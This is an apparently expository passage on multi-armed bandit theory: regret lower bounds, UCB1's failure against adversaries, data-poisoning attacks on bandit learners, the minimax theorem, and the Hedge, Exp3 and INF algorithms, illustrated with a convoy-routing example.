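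With K arms and T rounds, the hardest gap between the best arm and the rest is about $\sqrt{K/T}$. Suppose every arm has a mean loss of 1/2 except one, whose mean is lower by $\sqrt{K/T}$. A learner that divides its plays evenly gives each arm T/K of them. The average of that many losses of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of about $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{K/T}$, so even after all T rounds the gap is only about two standard deviations. The learner therefore can't reliably find the good arm until much of the game is over. It plays wrong arms in a constant fraction of the T rounds, and each such play adds $\sqrt{K/T}$ to its expected regret, for a total of order $\sqrt{KT}$. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the hardest gap shrinks as T grows.

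Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that every learner has pseudo-regret of at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$ in some environment where losses are drawn independently from fixed distributions. The environment may depend on the learner.

The gap in this lower bound depends on the horizon, even though a real route's gap is fixed. The dispatcher doesn't know the gap, so a guarantee for the next 10,000 convoys that covers every possible gap has to cover the worst one for that horizon. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, separate lower bounds that hold for some well-chosen hard problem, as this one does, from those that hold for every problem, as the Lai–Robbins bound does.

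UCB1 nearly achieves the worst-case rate. Arms with gaps below a threshold ε add at most εT in total to its pseudo-regret, while each other arm adds at most about 8 ln T/ε. Choosing ε to balance the two contributions gives a bound of order $\sqrt{KT \ln T}$ for every set of gaps. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of this kind and calls it minimax-optimal up to logarithmic factors. The extra logarithmic factor comes from the algorithm itself, since *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021) proves that UCB's regret reaches order $\sqrt{T \ln T}$ when the gap is about $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$. MOSS, a modified algorithm, removes this factor.

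Since the best achievable regret against an adversary is also of order $\sqrt{KT}$, a fixed distribution improves the worst case by no more than a constant factor. It helps much more when the gaps are well above $\sqrt{K/T}$, because the learner can identify the best arm early and stop choosing the others.

### The running example

Suppose there are ten arms with means near 1/2, and nine of them are worse than the best by 0.1. Each inferior arm then contributes 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5 to the Lai–Robbins coefficient, for a total of 45. This is half the coefficient in the earlier table of growth rates, where all constants were set to 1.

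| Rounds | Lai–Robbins leading term, 45 ln T | $\sqrt{KT}$ | UCB1's proved bound, 720 ln T + 3.9 | A wrong arm every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 414 | 316 | 6,635 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 622 | 3,162 | 9,951 | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 829 | 31,623 | 13,267 | 10 million |

Only the UCB1 column gives a proved upper bound for the running example. The figures for 45 ln T and $\sqrt{KT}$ are leading terms, not bounds. The $\sqrt{KT}$ column also describes harder problems, with gaps of about 0.03, 0.003 and 0.0003 in the three rows.

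The Lai–Robbins term bounds regret only asymptotically, so regret at a finite horizon can fall below it. Garivier and colleagues ran Thompson sampling 500 times on a problem with six arms, and its average regret stayed well below the term at every horizon they could reasonably simulate. They describe three phases. The learner first plays all arms about equally, and regret grows almost linearly. A transition follows as differences between the arms become visible, and regret finally grows logarithmically. They expect the first phase to last on the order of K/kl rounds, which is about 500 in the running example. With gaps of 0.001 it would be about 5 million, and a learner with a shorter horizon might never reach the logarithmic phase.

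At 10,000 rounds, UCB1's proven regret bound is uninformative because it exceeds the loss from playing a wrong arm every time. It becomes informative only after about 81,000 rounds. The algorithm can do better than its bound. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) derives a formula that is more useful for forecasting regret because it tracks UCB's actual regret at finite horizons and on individual problems.

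Auer and colleagues tested their algorithms on this ten-arm problem, among others, over 100,000 rounds. A variant called UCB1-Tuned, which also estimates each arm's variance, did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all the experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. They also tried a rule that explores at random with a probability falling as 1/t. It often did best when tuned to the problem, but its performance deteriorated quickly without that tuning. Its logarithmic regret guarantee requires the learner to know a lower bound on the smallest gap, which is rarely available.

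### Where the proof needs a fixed distribution

The proof of UCB1's logarithmic bound relies on the fixed distribution in four places.

1. The regret formula multiplies each arm's number of plays by its gap. This requires one best arm and one gap per arm for the whole game. If the gaps change, the cost of a play depends on when it happens.
2. Hoeffding's inequality, which the proof uses for both the best arm and the inferior one, requires every new loss from an arm to have the same mean, whatever the earlier losses were.
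3. The proof indexes losses by the number of plays and ignores the date. The 50th loss from an arm must have the same mean whether the learner observes it in round 200 or round 200,000, and whatever led the learner to choose that arm. This excludes an opponent who reacts.
4. After $8 \ln T/\Delta^2$ plays, the proof treats an arm as settled for the rest of the game, apart from rare errors. Old evidence must therefore never go out of date.

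All four concern the mean. Auer and colleagues note that successive losses from an arm need not be independent or identically distributed, as long as each has the same expected value given the arm's earlier losses. Losses on different arms may also depend on one another. Kosoy adds that the distribution may change in response to the whole history of play if the mean stays fixed, though the constants are then larger. For example, a saboteur might choose between destroying half of each convoy on a road and flipping a fair coin to decide whether to destroy all of it or none. The road's mean loss is 0.5 either way, so regret still grows logarithmically. If he can change the mean, UCB1 and Thompson sampling can both have almost linear regret.

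## How an adversary defeats a predictable rule and why the choice must be random

UCB1 is deterministic, so anyone who knows its formula, its tie-breaking order and the losses so far can work out which arm it will play next. In every round, an adversary with that knowledge can set a loss of 1 on that arm and 0 on all the others.

The learner then loses T in total. Each round puts a loss on only one arm, so the losses of all K arms together also come to T, and at least one arm has a total of T/K or less. The regret is therefore at least

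$$T - \frac{T}{K} = T\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With ten arms and a million rounds, that is 900,000. The argument relies only on UCB1's choices being predictable, so it applies to every deterministic rule. Full information doesn't help either, because a dispatcher whose scouts report on all ten roads still needs a rule for turning their reports into a choice, and the ambusher can apply the same rule.

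This negative result doesn't require an adaptive adversary, although *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) states it for one. A deterministic rule responds only to its feedback, which the adversary produces, so the adversary can run a copy of the rule in advance. For each of the T rows of losses, it sees which arm the copy picks, fills in the row and gives the copy its loss. Slivkins accordingly proves the bound for an oblivious adversary. The survey *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls the result Cover's impossibility result.

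Here are six days of UCB1 on three routes, where ties go to the earlier letter:

| Day | Route A | Route B | Route C | Learner plays | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | | 6 |

The dispatcher loses six convoys but would have lost two by staying on any single route. UCB1 cycles through the routes because every loss it observes is 1, so the average losses are equal and the least-used route has the lowest index.

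### Where the UCB1 proof fails

Over a million rounds with ten arms, this adversary makes UCB1 play each arm 100,000 times and observe a loss of 1 every time. Each arm's true average loss is 0.1. After 100,000 plays the confidence width is about 0.017, so the observed average is wrong by more than 50 widths. If the losses were independent random draws, the probability of an error of even one width would be at most $10^{-24}$ by Hoeffding's inequality.

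The inequality doesn't apply here because an arm's loss is 1 when the learner plays it and 0 otherwise, so the losses the learner observes are not a fair sample. From about round 120, the best arm's average loss is too high by at least its width in every round, but the proof requires this to be rare.

The regret formula also fails. All ten arms have the same total loss, so every gap is zero and the formula gives a regret of zero instead of 900,000.

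### A change that affects every arm equally

Zimmert and Seldin tested UCB1 in an environment much milder than one with an opponent who simulates the learner. The same arm is always the best and the gap Δ never changes; only the general level of the losses does. In one kind of phase, the best arm has a mean loss of 0 and all the others have Δ. In the other, the means are 1 − Δ and 1. The phases alternate, and each is 1.6 times as long as the one before. For a dispatcher, this would be a war that flares up and dies down on all ten roads together, while route A stays safer than the rest by the same margin.

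Each algorithm ran 100 times, for up to 10 million rounds, with different numbers of arms and different gaps. UCB1 and Thompson sampling both had almost linear regret. The change of level had little effect on the other algorithms, which included Exp3, a version of exponential weights designed for adversarial environments, and Tsallis-INF, designed for both stochastic and adversarial environments.

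A likely reason is that each phase moves the running averages a long way. The phases lengthen so fast that each one contains 37.5% of all rounds played by the time it ends. With a gap of 0.1, the average loss of an inferior arm that the learner plays constantly swings between about 0.45 and 0.65. This swing is twice the gap and doesn't shrink as the game goes on. Because the learner updates only the arm it plays, it compares one arm's current average with another arm's average from an earlier phase.

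Suppose early bad luck has made an inferior arm the favourite. When losses are low on every arm, the favourite's average loss falls and the learner has little reason to try another. When losses are high, that average climbs until the best arm looks worth another try. But the best arm now has a mean loss of 0.9, so trying it makes its record worse. If the learner stays with an inferior arm for all 10 million rounds, its pseudo-regret is 1 million.

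Random choice is not enough to protect an algorithm if the estimates behind it can be systematically wrong. Thompson sampling, for example, makes random draws that represent its uncertainty about a mean it assumes to be fixed, and this uncertainty shrinks with every play. After 10,000 plays of an arm with an average near 1/2, the draws have a standard deviation of about 0.005, which is far too small to make up for an average that is off by 0.2.

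This failure depends on the usual prior and on bandit feedback. In *Thompson Sampling for Adversarial Bit Prediction* (2019), the learner predicts the next bit of a sequence and then sees the bit, so it also knows the other prediction's loss. Thompson sampling's regret there is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$ on the worst sequences and constant on the best. *Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (2025) also assumes this full information, but it replaces the prior over fixed means with a prior over the strategies of a strong adversary. It builds on a 2016 result by Gravin and colleagues that the exact equilibrium strategy for three arms with discounted losses is a form of Thompson sampling.

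### Falsified feedback

In the cases so far, the losses were real. An attacker may instead control only what the learner is told about them. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees which arm the learner played and the reward it received, then changes the reported reward before the learner sees it. The attacker wants the learner to play one inferior arm, the target, almost always, while changing the reports as little as possible.

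The attacker makes the other arms look worse than the target. An efficient learner then seldom plays those arms, so the attacker has few reports to falsify. Making the target look better instead would require altering a report in almost every round.

In this version of the running example, the best road loses 50% of its convoys, the other nine lose 60%, and the target is one of those nine. Whenever the learner uses any road but the target, the attacker reports some arrivals as losses, raising that road's apparent loss rate to 70%. The reports now come from a fixed distribution in which the target is the best arm by 0.1. UCB1's guarantee applies to these reports and limits the learner to about 11,060 expected uses of each other road in a million rounds. The attacker falsifies 20% of the reports from the best road and 10% of those from the remaining eight, so he expects to send at most about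 11,060 false reports, or 1.1% of all rounds. The learner's true pseudo-regret is at least 98,900, out of a possible 100,000.

Over 100 million rounds, he needs at most about 14,740 false reports. A learner that performed near the Lai–Robbins rate would take even fewer to mislead. It would use each of the other roads about 640 times in a million rounds, so about 640 false reports would be enough.

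This attacker knows the true means, but Jun and colleagues showed that he doesn't need to. He can use running averages instead, altering each report just enough to keep the other arms' averages safely below the target's. The total change grows only like log T against UCB and against ε-greedy, a rule that explores at random at a falling rate. In their simulation with two arms and 10 million rounds, UCB played the target in all but two rounds, compared with only 156 rounds without the attack.

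Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, reduced the total reward corruption needed to attack UCB and Thompson sampling to about $\sqrt{\log T}$ and proved that no attack can succeed with much less. The attacker increases the margin exponentially with the number of times the learner plays an arm the attacker doesn't want, so the learner plays such an arm only about $\log \log T$ times. Attacking ε-greedy still takes corruption on the order of $\log T$, because that rule keeps exploring regardless of the data.

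An attacker can succeed without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, gave such an attack, in which the total change to the rewards grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They also showed how an attacker can alter a news site's stored clicks when the site collects clicks by day and updates its algorithm at night.

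Jun and colleagues let the attacker change any genuine report by any amount, which few attackers could do. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) allow the attacker only to add fake records with values in the normal range, as someone might post fake reviews. The attacker waits until the learner has played an arm often enough that the arm's confidence width will stay small until the end of the game. He then adds enough low-valued fake records to push the arm's average below the target's, so UCB stops choosing it.

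An experiment tested this attack on ratings of ten films, with the least popular film as the target. The attacker waited until each of the other films had been shown about 346 times before adding fake records. At a million rounds, UCB was choosing the target 99.68% of the time. When the attacker added the same number of fake records at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time, so the attack depends heavily on timing. The learner in these tests accepted every record. A site that filters or audits its reviews should be harder to mislead, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

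An algorithm designed for adversarial losses can still fail when an attacker falsifies the losses it observes. Its guarantee covers only the observed losses, so its regret can be low on those but high on the true losses. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* studies such attacks.

### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

Suppose the dispatcher and the ambusher each pick one of two roads on a single day, and the ambusher destroys the convoy if he picks the same road as her. This is the game of *matching pennies*. If he can predict her choice, she loses the convoy for certain. If she tosses a fair coin, she loses it with probability 1/2 whatever he does, even if he knows she is choosing by coin toss. She can't guarantee a lower probability, because he can toss a coin too.

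John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game in which one side's loss is the other's gain has a value of this kind. Let $M_{ij}$ be the dispatcher's loss when she picks i and the ambusher picks j, and let p and q be the probabilities with which they choose. The *minimax theorem* is

$$\min_p \max_q \sum_{i,j} p_i\, q_j\, M_{ij} = \max_q \min_p \sum_{i,j} p_i\, q_j\, M_{ij}$$

On the left side, she announces her probabilities and he responds, while on the right the order is reversed. The two sides are equal, so she loses nothing by going first as long as she reveals only her probabilities. Without randomisation, the left side would be 1 in matching pennies and the right side would be 0.

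Randomising also protects against the table of losses on which UCB1 loses a million convoys. A dispatcher who picks among the ten roads at random expects to lose 100,000 convoys on that table, the same as on any fixed road, so her pseudo-regret is zero. But when one road is better than the others, as in the running example, picking at random gives her linear regret, so she has to learn as well as randomise.

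The theorem also applies to the game of T rounds as a whole. If every loss is 0 or 1, the number of possible tables is finite. The learner can choose any deterministic rule, the adversary can choose any table of losses, and a randomised learner is a probability distribution over deterministic rules. The theorem implies that the smallest expected regret a randomised learner can guarantee on every table equals the expected regret of the best deterministic rule when the adversary must first announce the distribution from which it will draw the table, and chooses the worst distribution for the learner.

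A good randomised learner therefore exists if, for each announced distribution, some deterministic rule does well. To prove a limit on how well any learner can do, it is enough to find one distribution on which every deterministic rule does badly. *Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints* (2021) uses this second argument to extend a lower bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ from deterministic to randomised algorithms.

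Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi write that randomising lets the learner "surprise" the adversary, which is enough to reduce regret essentially to the minimax level of the stochastic problem. With ten arms, a million rounds and constants set to 1, regret is about 3,162, compared with at least 900,000 for a deterministic rule. The minimax theorem gives no practical way to find such a randomised learner, because even a short game has an enormous number of deterministic rules.

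### What must stay secret

Randomising doesn't help against an anticipatory adversary, which sees the learner's draw before it sets the losses. It can put a loss of 1 on the drawn arm and 0 on the others, so the regret is again at least T(1 − 1/K). The same happens if the adversary can predict the draw, as it can when the learner uses a pseudo-random number generator with a known seed, which is a deterministic rule. The learner may generate all its random numbers before the first round, as long as the adversary can't infer the later ones from the learner's earlier choices.

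An adversary that sees the draw in only a fraction q of the rounds can still force regret of at least qT(1 − 1/K) by attacking in those rounds and setting every loss to 0 in the others. With ten arms and a million rounds, seeing 1% of the draws lets it force regret of at least 9,000, almost three times the $\sqrt{KT}$ figure.

Timing matters in the same way when an attacker falsifies reports. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compares an attacker who must act before the learner chooses with one who acts afterwards. To hide the best arm, the first attacker must falsify that arm's loss in every round, because he doesn't know when the learner will play it. The second needs to falsify it only when the learner plays that arm. If the learner knows the attacker's total budget C, the attack adds regret of order C in the first case and KC in the second.

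They defend against the second attacker by adding C/n to the confidence width of an arm with n plays, which allows for the most he could have shifted its average. This works much less well if the learner doesn't know the budget C. For that case, Wang and colleagues prove an additive bound that contains a term of order $KC^2$. With ten arms, a budget of 100 and constants set to 1, the attack adds 1,000 to the regret bound if the learner knows the budget and 100,000 if it doesn't. The larger figure is the most the learner could lose in a million rounds of the running example.

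When an attacker sees the learner's choice before acting, the learner has to trade efficiency against safety. Wang and colleagues restate a general result that an attacker with a budget of order R can force linear regret on an algorithm that has regret R without an attack.

### When a learner needs no randomness

The lower bound for deterministic rules assumes that the adversary can assign a loss of 1 to the chosen action and 0 to every other. It can't do this if the actions form a *convex set*, meaning that any average of two actions is itself an action, and the losses are *convex*, meaning that the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. For example, if the dispatcher can divide each day's cargo among the ten roads and sends a tenth down each, an ambusher who blocks one road gets only a tenth of the cargo, even if he knows the plan.

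She can improve the division by *gradient descent*, which involves no random choice. Let $x_t$ be the vector of shares on day t and $g_t$ the gradient of that day's loss, which here is simply the list of losses on the ten roads. She moves a small step η against the gradient and then to the nearest valid division, an operation written Π:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi(x_t - \eta\, g_t)$$

The proof follows her distance from an arbitrary fixed division u. Moving to the nearest valid division never takes her further from u, so

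$$\|x_{t+1} - u\|^2 \le \|x_t - u\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t \cdot (x_t - u) + \eta^2 \|g_t\|^2$$

Convexity ensures that her extra loss compared with u on day t is at most $g_t \cdot (x_t - u)$. Whenever this quantity is large, the step brings her closer to u, and that can't go on for long because the distance can't fall below zero. If the initial distance is at most D and no gradient is longer than G, adding up the T inequalities gives

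$$\text{regret} \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\, G^2 T}{2}$$

The best step size is $D/(G\sqrt{T})$, which gives a regret bound of $DG\sqrt{T}$. For ten roads and an even division at the start, D is $\sqrt{0.9}$ and G is $\sqrt{10}$, so the regret is at most $3\sqrt{T}$, or 3,000 in a million rounds. This holds for every sequence of losses, even if the adversary sees each division before it acts. The number-guessing game, where the learner guesses the average of past numbers, also needs no randomness because its losses are convex too.

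Randomness can still help in a convex problem if the learner has another choice to hide from the adversary. In *Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints*, the learner can choose when to ask for a hint about the next loss. A randomised learner achieves logarithmic regret over $T$ rounds with about $\sqrt{T}$ hints, while a deterministic one needs at least on the order of $T/\log T$, even if every hint is perfect. With constants set to 1, a million rounds would require 1,000 hints for the randomised learner and about 72,000 for the deterministic one. The adversary can predict when a deterministic learner will ask and save its harmful losses for the other rounds.

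A dispatcher who can't divide a convoy can use the same shares as probabilities. Her expected loss then equals the loss on the divided cargo, so the bound of $3\sqrt{T}$ applies to her expected regret against an oblivious adversary. She can publish the probabilities, but she has to keep each day's draw secret until the ambusher has made his choice. She needs the losses on all ten roads to compute the gradient. With bandit feedback, she sees only the loss on the road she used and has to estimate the other nine.

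## Algorithms that learn against an adversary

With full information, gradient descent updates the dispatcher's probabilities by adding and subtracting. Multiplying them by factors instead gives a smaller regret bound, especially when there are many roads, and most algorithms for adversarial bandits build on this multiplicative update.

### Hedge

The learner gives each arm a weight, starting at 1, and plays arm i with probability $p_{t,i} = w_{t,i}/W_t$, where $W_t$ is the total weight in round t. When it sees the losses, it shrinks each weight according to the arm's loss:

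$$w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta\, \ell_{t,i}}$$

The learning rate η determines how strongly one round's losses affect the next choice. This rule is known as *exponential weights* or *Hedge*.

James Hannan's 1957 method for repeated games added a random amount to each action's total past payoff and chose the action with the highest result. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth later introduced multiplicative weights for combining experts' yes-or-no predictions, cutting the weight of every expert that erred. In 1997, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire extended their method to any losses between 0 and 1 and named it Hedge. If the random amounts in Hannan's method follow a Gumbel distribution of the right scale, it chooses each action with exactly the same probability as Hedge.

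Here are three days on three routes. The learning rate is ln 2, so a lost convoy halves a route's weight.

| Day | Losses of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected loss | Weights afterwards | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1 |

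The dispatcher expects to lose 1.82 convoys in three days. Route B would have lost one, so her expected regret is 0.82.

### The proof by total weight

When Hedge's expected loss is large, much of the weight is on arms whose weights are about to shrink, so the total weight falls sharply. But the total is never less than the weight of the best arm. The proof turns these two facts into inequalities.

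By a result called Hoeffding's lemma, a random loss between 0 and 1 with mean m satisfies $\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{-\eta \ell}] \le -\eta m + \eta^2/8$. Hedge's expected loss in round t is $m_t = \sum_i p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}$, so

$$\ln \frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \ln \sum_i p_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}} \le -\eta\, m_t + \frac{\eta^2}{8}$$

The total weight starts at K. Let L be Hedge's total expected loss and L* the total loss of the best arm. The best arm's weight ends at $e^{-\eta L^*}$, and adding up the T inequalities gives

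$$-\eta L^* - \ln K \;\le\; \ln W_{T+1} - \ln K \;\le\; -\eta L + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}$$

Rearranging,

$$L - L^* \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

A small learning rate increases the first term because the learner is slow to stop choosing bad arms, while a large one increases the second because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The bound is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln K/T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{T \ln K/2}$.

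For ten arms and a million rounds, Hedge's learning rate is about 0.0043 and its bound is about 1,070, compared with 3,000 for gradient descent. With 1,000 arms, Hedge's bound rises only to about 1,860, while gradient descent's rises to about 31,600. No learner can improve on the order $\sqrt{T \ln K}$, because chance alone can give the best of K equally good arms a lead of that order.

### Estimating the losses of unplayed arms

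With bandit feedback, the dispatcher sees only one road's loss, but the formula needs the losses of all ten. According to *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015), most principled bandit algorithms solve this by running a full-information method, such as exponential weights or a rule like Hannan's, on estimated losses.

The usual estimate comes from *importance weighting*. The learner divides the loss it observes by the probability with which it chose that arm, and enters 0 for every other arm:

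$$\hat{\ell}_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \ell_{t,i}/p_{t,i} & \text{if the learner played arm } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the dispatcher uses a road with probability 0.1 and loses the convoy, she records a loss of 10 for that road. On a day when the road is blocked, she records 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9, which averages to the true loss of 1. In general, the estimate's expected value is $p_{t,i} \times \ell_{t,i}/p_{t,i} + (1 - p_{t,i}) \times 0 = \ell_{t,i}$, so it is *unbiased*.

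The adversary that defeated UCB1 made each road's observed average loss 1 when its true average was 0.1. It can't create this bias here if it sets the losses before the draw. The totals for different arms are also comparable because the learner estimates every arm's loss in every round, as *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) explains. This is probably why Exp3 coped with the changes in the general level of losses that misled UCB1.

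The estimates are unbiased but noisy. The average of the squared estimate is $\ell_{t,i}^2/p_{t,i}$, so for a blocked road it is 10 when the algorithm chooses that road with probability 0.1 and 1,000 when the probability is 0.001.

### Exp3

Hedge run on importance-weighted losses is called Exp3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation". Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues introduced the adversarial bandit problem to computer science in *Gambling in a rigged casino* (1995). Their journal version, *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), makes no statistical assumptions about how the slot machines produce payoffs. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, Alfredo Baños studied an equivalent problem in 1968, as a repeated game in which a player sees only its own payoffs.

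Suppose the dispatcher begins with equal weights on three routes and a learning rate of ln 2, then loses a convoy on B. The estimated loss is 3, so B's weight falls to 1/8 and its probability to 1/17. The dispatcher would have lost the convoy on C too, but C's weight stays at 1. Exp3 needs a much smaller learning rate than Hedge to average out such errors.

The proof has to change because Hoeffding's lemma doesn't apply to estimates larger than 1. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use the inequality $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$, which holds for every x ≥ 0. The term $\eta^2/8$ then becomes $\eta^2/2$ times the average squared estimate, with each arm weighted by its probability. The expected value of that average is

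$$\sum_i p_{t,i} \times \frac{\ell_{t,i}^2}{p_{t,i}} = \sum_i \ell_{t,i}^2 \le K$$

An arm with a low probability has a noisy estimate but also a small influence on the average, and the two effects cancel. Each arm therefore contributes at most 1, and all K arms together at most K. The regret bound becomes

$$\bar{R}_T \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K T}{2}$$

With $\eta = \sqrt{2 \ln K/(KT)}$, this equals $\sqrt{2TK \ln K}$. For ten arms and a million rounds, the learning rate is about 0.0007, and the bound is about 6,800.

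The original Exp3 also picked an arm uniformly at random in a small fraction of rounds. Gilles Stoltz showed in 2005 that the bound on pseudo-regret holds without this. When the dispatcher loses convoys on her favourite road, the road's estimated total loss rises and she becomes more likely to choose the others. If she loses none there, she has less reason to try another road, but no other road could have done better on those days.

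If the horizon is unknown, the learner can use $\eta_t = \sqrt{\ln K/(tK)}$ in round $t$. The bound is then $2\sqrt{TK \ln K}$, or about 9,600 in the running example. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) keeps this bound while reducing the expected computation per round from order $K$ to a constant, which matters when there are many arms.

Noise in the estimates causes further difficulty when several learners cooperate. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (Qiu, Zhang and Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) considers learners that each observe a local loss, share information only with their neighbours, and try to minimise the average loss across the network. Earlier algorithms updated in every round, before the noisy estimates had spread through the network, and had regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Qiu and colleagues restore the $\sqrt{T}$ rate, up to logarithmic factors, by holding the probabilities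 fixed for a block of rounds while estimates from the previous block spread.

### Hiding the best arm

No bandit algorithm can avoid the factor $\sqrt{K}$, because the lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for fixed distributions also applies against an adversary. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that bound using a problem in which one arm is slightly better than the others, which are identical.

Suppose a deterministic learner faces K arms with the same mean loss, close to 1/2. Over T rounds, it plays an arm T/K times on average. If the mean of one randomly chosen arm is then lowered by ε, each play of that arm provides about 2ε² units of evidence, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the learner gets about 2ε²T/K units on average.

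By Pinsker's inequality, D units of evidence can change the probability of any event by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Averaged over the possible positions of the good arm, the learner therefore plays it in at most a fraction $1/K + \varepsilon\sqrt{T/K}$ of the rounds. Every other round adds ε to the pseudo-regret, so the average pseudo-regret is at least about

$$\varepsilon T \left(1 - \frac{1}{K} - \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{T}{K}}\right)$$

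The adversary maximises this with $\varepsilon = \frac{1}{2}(1 - 1/K)\sqrt{K/T}$, which gives $\frac{1}{4}(1 - 1/K)^2\sqrt{KT}$. For ten arms and a million rounds, the gap is about 0.0014 and the regret is at least about 640. Every deterministic learner has at least this much regret on average over these random tables, so an oblivious adversary can force the same expected regret on a randomised learner.

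With full information, the learner would observe the good arm T times instead of about T/K times. The hidden gap would have to be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, and the lower bound would be of order $\sqrt{T}$.

### Removing the logarithm

Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck removed the remaining factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$ in 2009 with INF, the Implicitly Normalized Forecaster. INF makes an arm's probability fall as a power of its estimated total loss $\hat{L}_i$, instead of exponentially. One version uses

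$$p_i = \frac{1}{\eta^2(\hat{L}_i - C)^2}$$

where C is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is also the formula behind Tsallis-INF. If an arm's estimated total exceeds a clear leader's by 10/η, its probability is about 0.00005 under Exp3 and 0.008 under INF. INF therefore plays apparently bad arms more often, which makes their estimates less noisy.

The two terms of the regret bound become $2\sqrt{K}/\eta$ and $\eta\sqrt{K}\,T$, and the best learning rate gives a bound of $2\sqrt{2KT}$. For ten arms and a million rounds, this is about 8,900, compared with 6,800 for Exp3. The bound has no logarithmic factor, but it is smaller than Exp3's only when there are at least 55 arms.

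Zimmert and Seldin improve the constant with a less noisy estimate. In most cases, the learner subtracts 1/2 from the observed loss before dividing by the probability, then adds 1/2 to every arm's estimate. If the dispatcher chooses a blocked road with probability 0.1, the road's estimate is 5.5 when the dispatcher uses it and 0.5 otherwise. The mean is still 1, but the variance falls from 9 to 2.25. The leading constant of their adversarial bound is within a factor of 15 of the best lower bound they cite.

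### What the bounds mean per round

The gaps of 0.1 in the running example don't appear in these bounds, which hold for every table of losses. This is also why Exp3 can lose more than necessary when the losses come from a fixed distribution. With ten arms, the figures are:

| Rounds | Hedge, full information | Exp3, bandit feedback | Exp3 per round | Lower bound, bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
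| 10,000 | 107 | 679 | 0.068 | 64 |
| 1 million | 1,073 | 6,786 | 0.0068 | 640 |
| 100 million | 10,730 | 67,861 | 0.00068 | 6,404 |

If the best road loses 50% of its convoys over a million rounds, a dispatcher using Exp3 can expect to lose at most 50.7%. A dispatcher who has scouts on every road and uses Hedge can expect to lose at most 50.1%.

A useful guarantee may require a very long horizon. Hedge needs about 11,500 rounds to bring the bound on average regret down to 0.01, and Exp3 needs about 460,000. At one convoy a day, that is 32 years with scouts (Hedge) and about 1,260 years without them (Exp3). A computer network that sends thousands of packets a second completes either number of rounds within minutes.

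### Averages and bad runs

These bounds limit the average regret over the learner's random draws, but a user may run the algorithm only once. With full information, a single run's regret is unlikely to exceed the average by much. An oblivious adversary's table fixes all of Hedge's probabilities in advance, so chance affects only which arms it draws. By Hoeffding's inequality, the total loss over a million rounds exceeds its expected value by more than about 1,520 with probability at most 1%. Hedge's regret with ten arms is therefore below about 2,600 in at least 99% of runs.

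Exp3's random draws also determine what it learns, and one unlucky draw can mislead it for the rest of the game. Suppose it chooses between two roads every day for a million days. In the first half, road A has no loss and road B has a loss of 0.3 each day. In the second half, A has a loss of 1 each day and B has none. Road B is better in hindsight, with a total loss of 150,000 against A's 500,000.

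During the first half, Exp3 almost stops choosing B. If B's probability has fallen to one in two million and the dispatcher draws it, she divides its loss of 0.3 by that probability and records 600,000. In the second half, A's estimated total then grows by about 1 a day, so it can't overtake B's before the game ends. She keeps choosing A and loses about 500,000, for a regret of 350,000. Exp3's bound on expected regret for two arms is 1,665.

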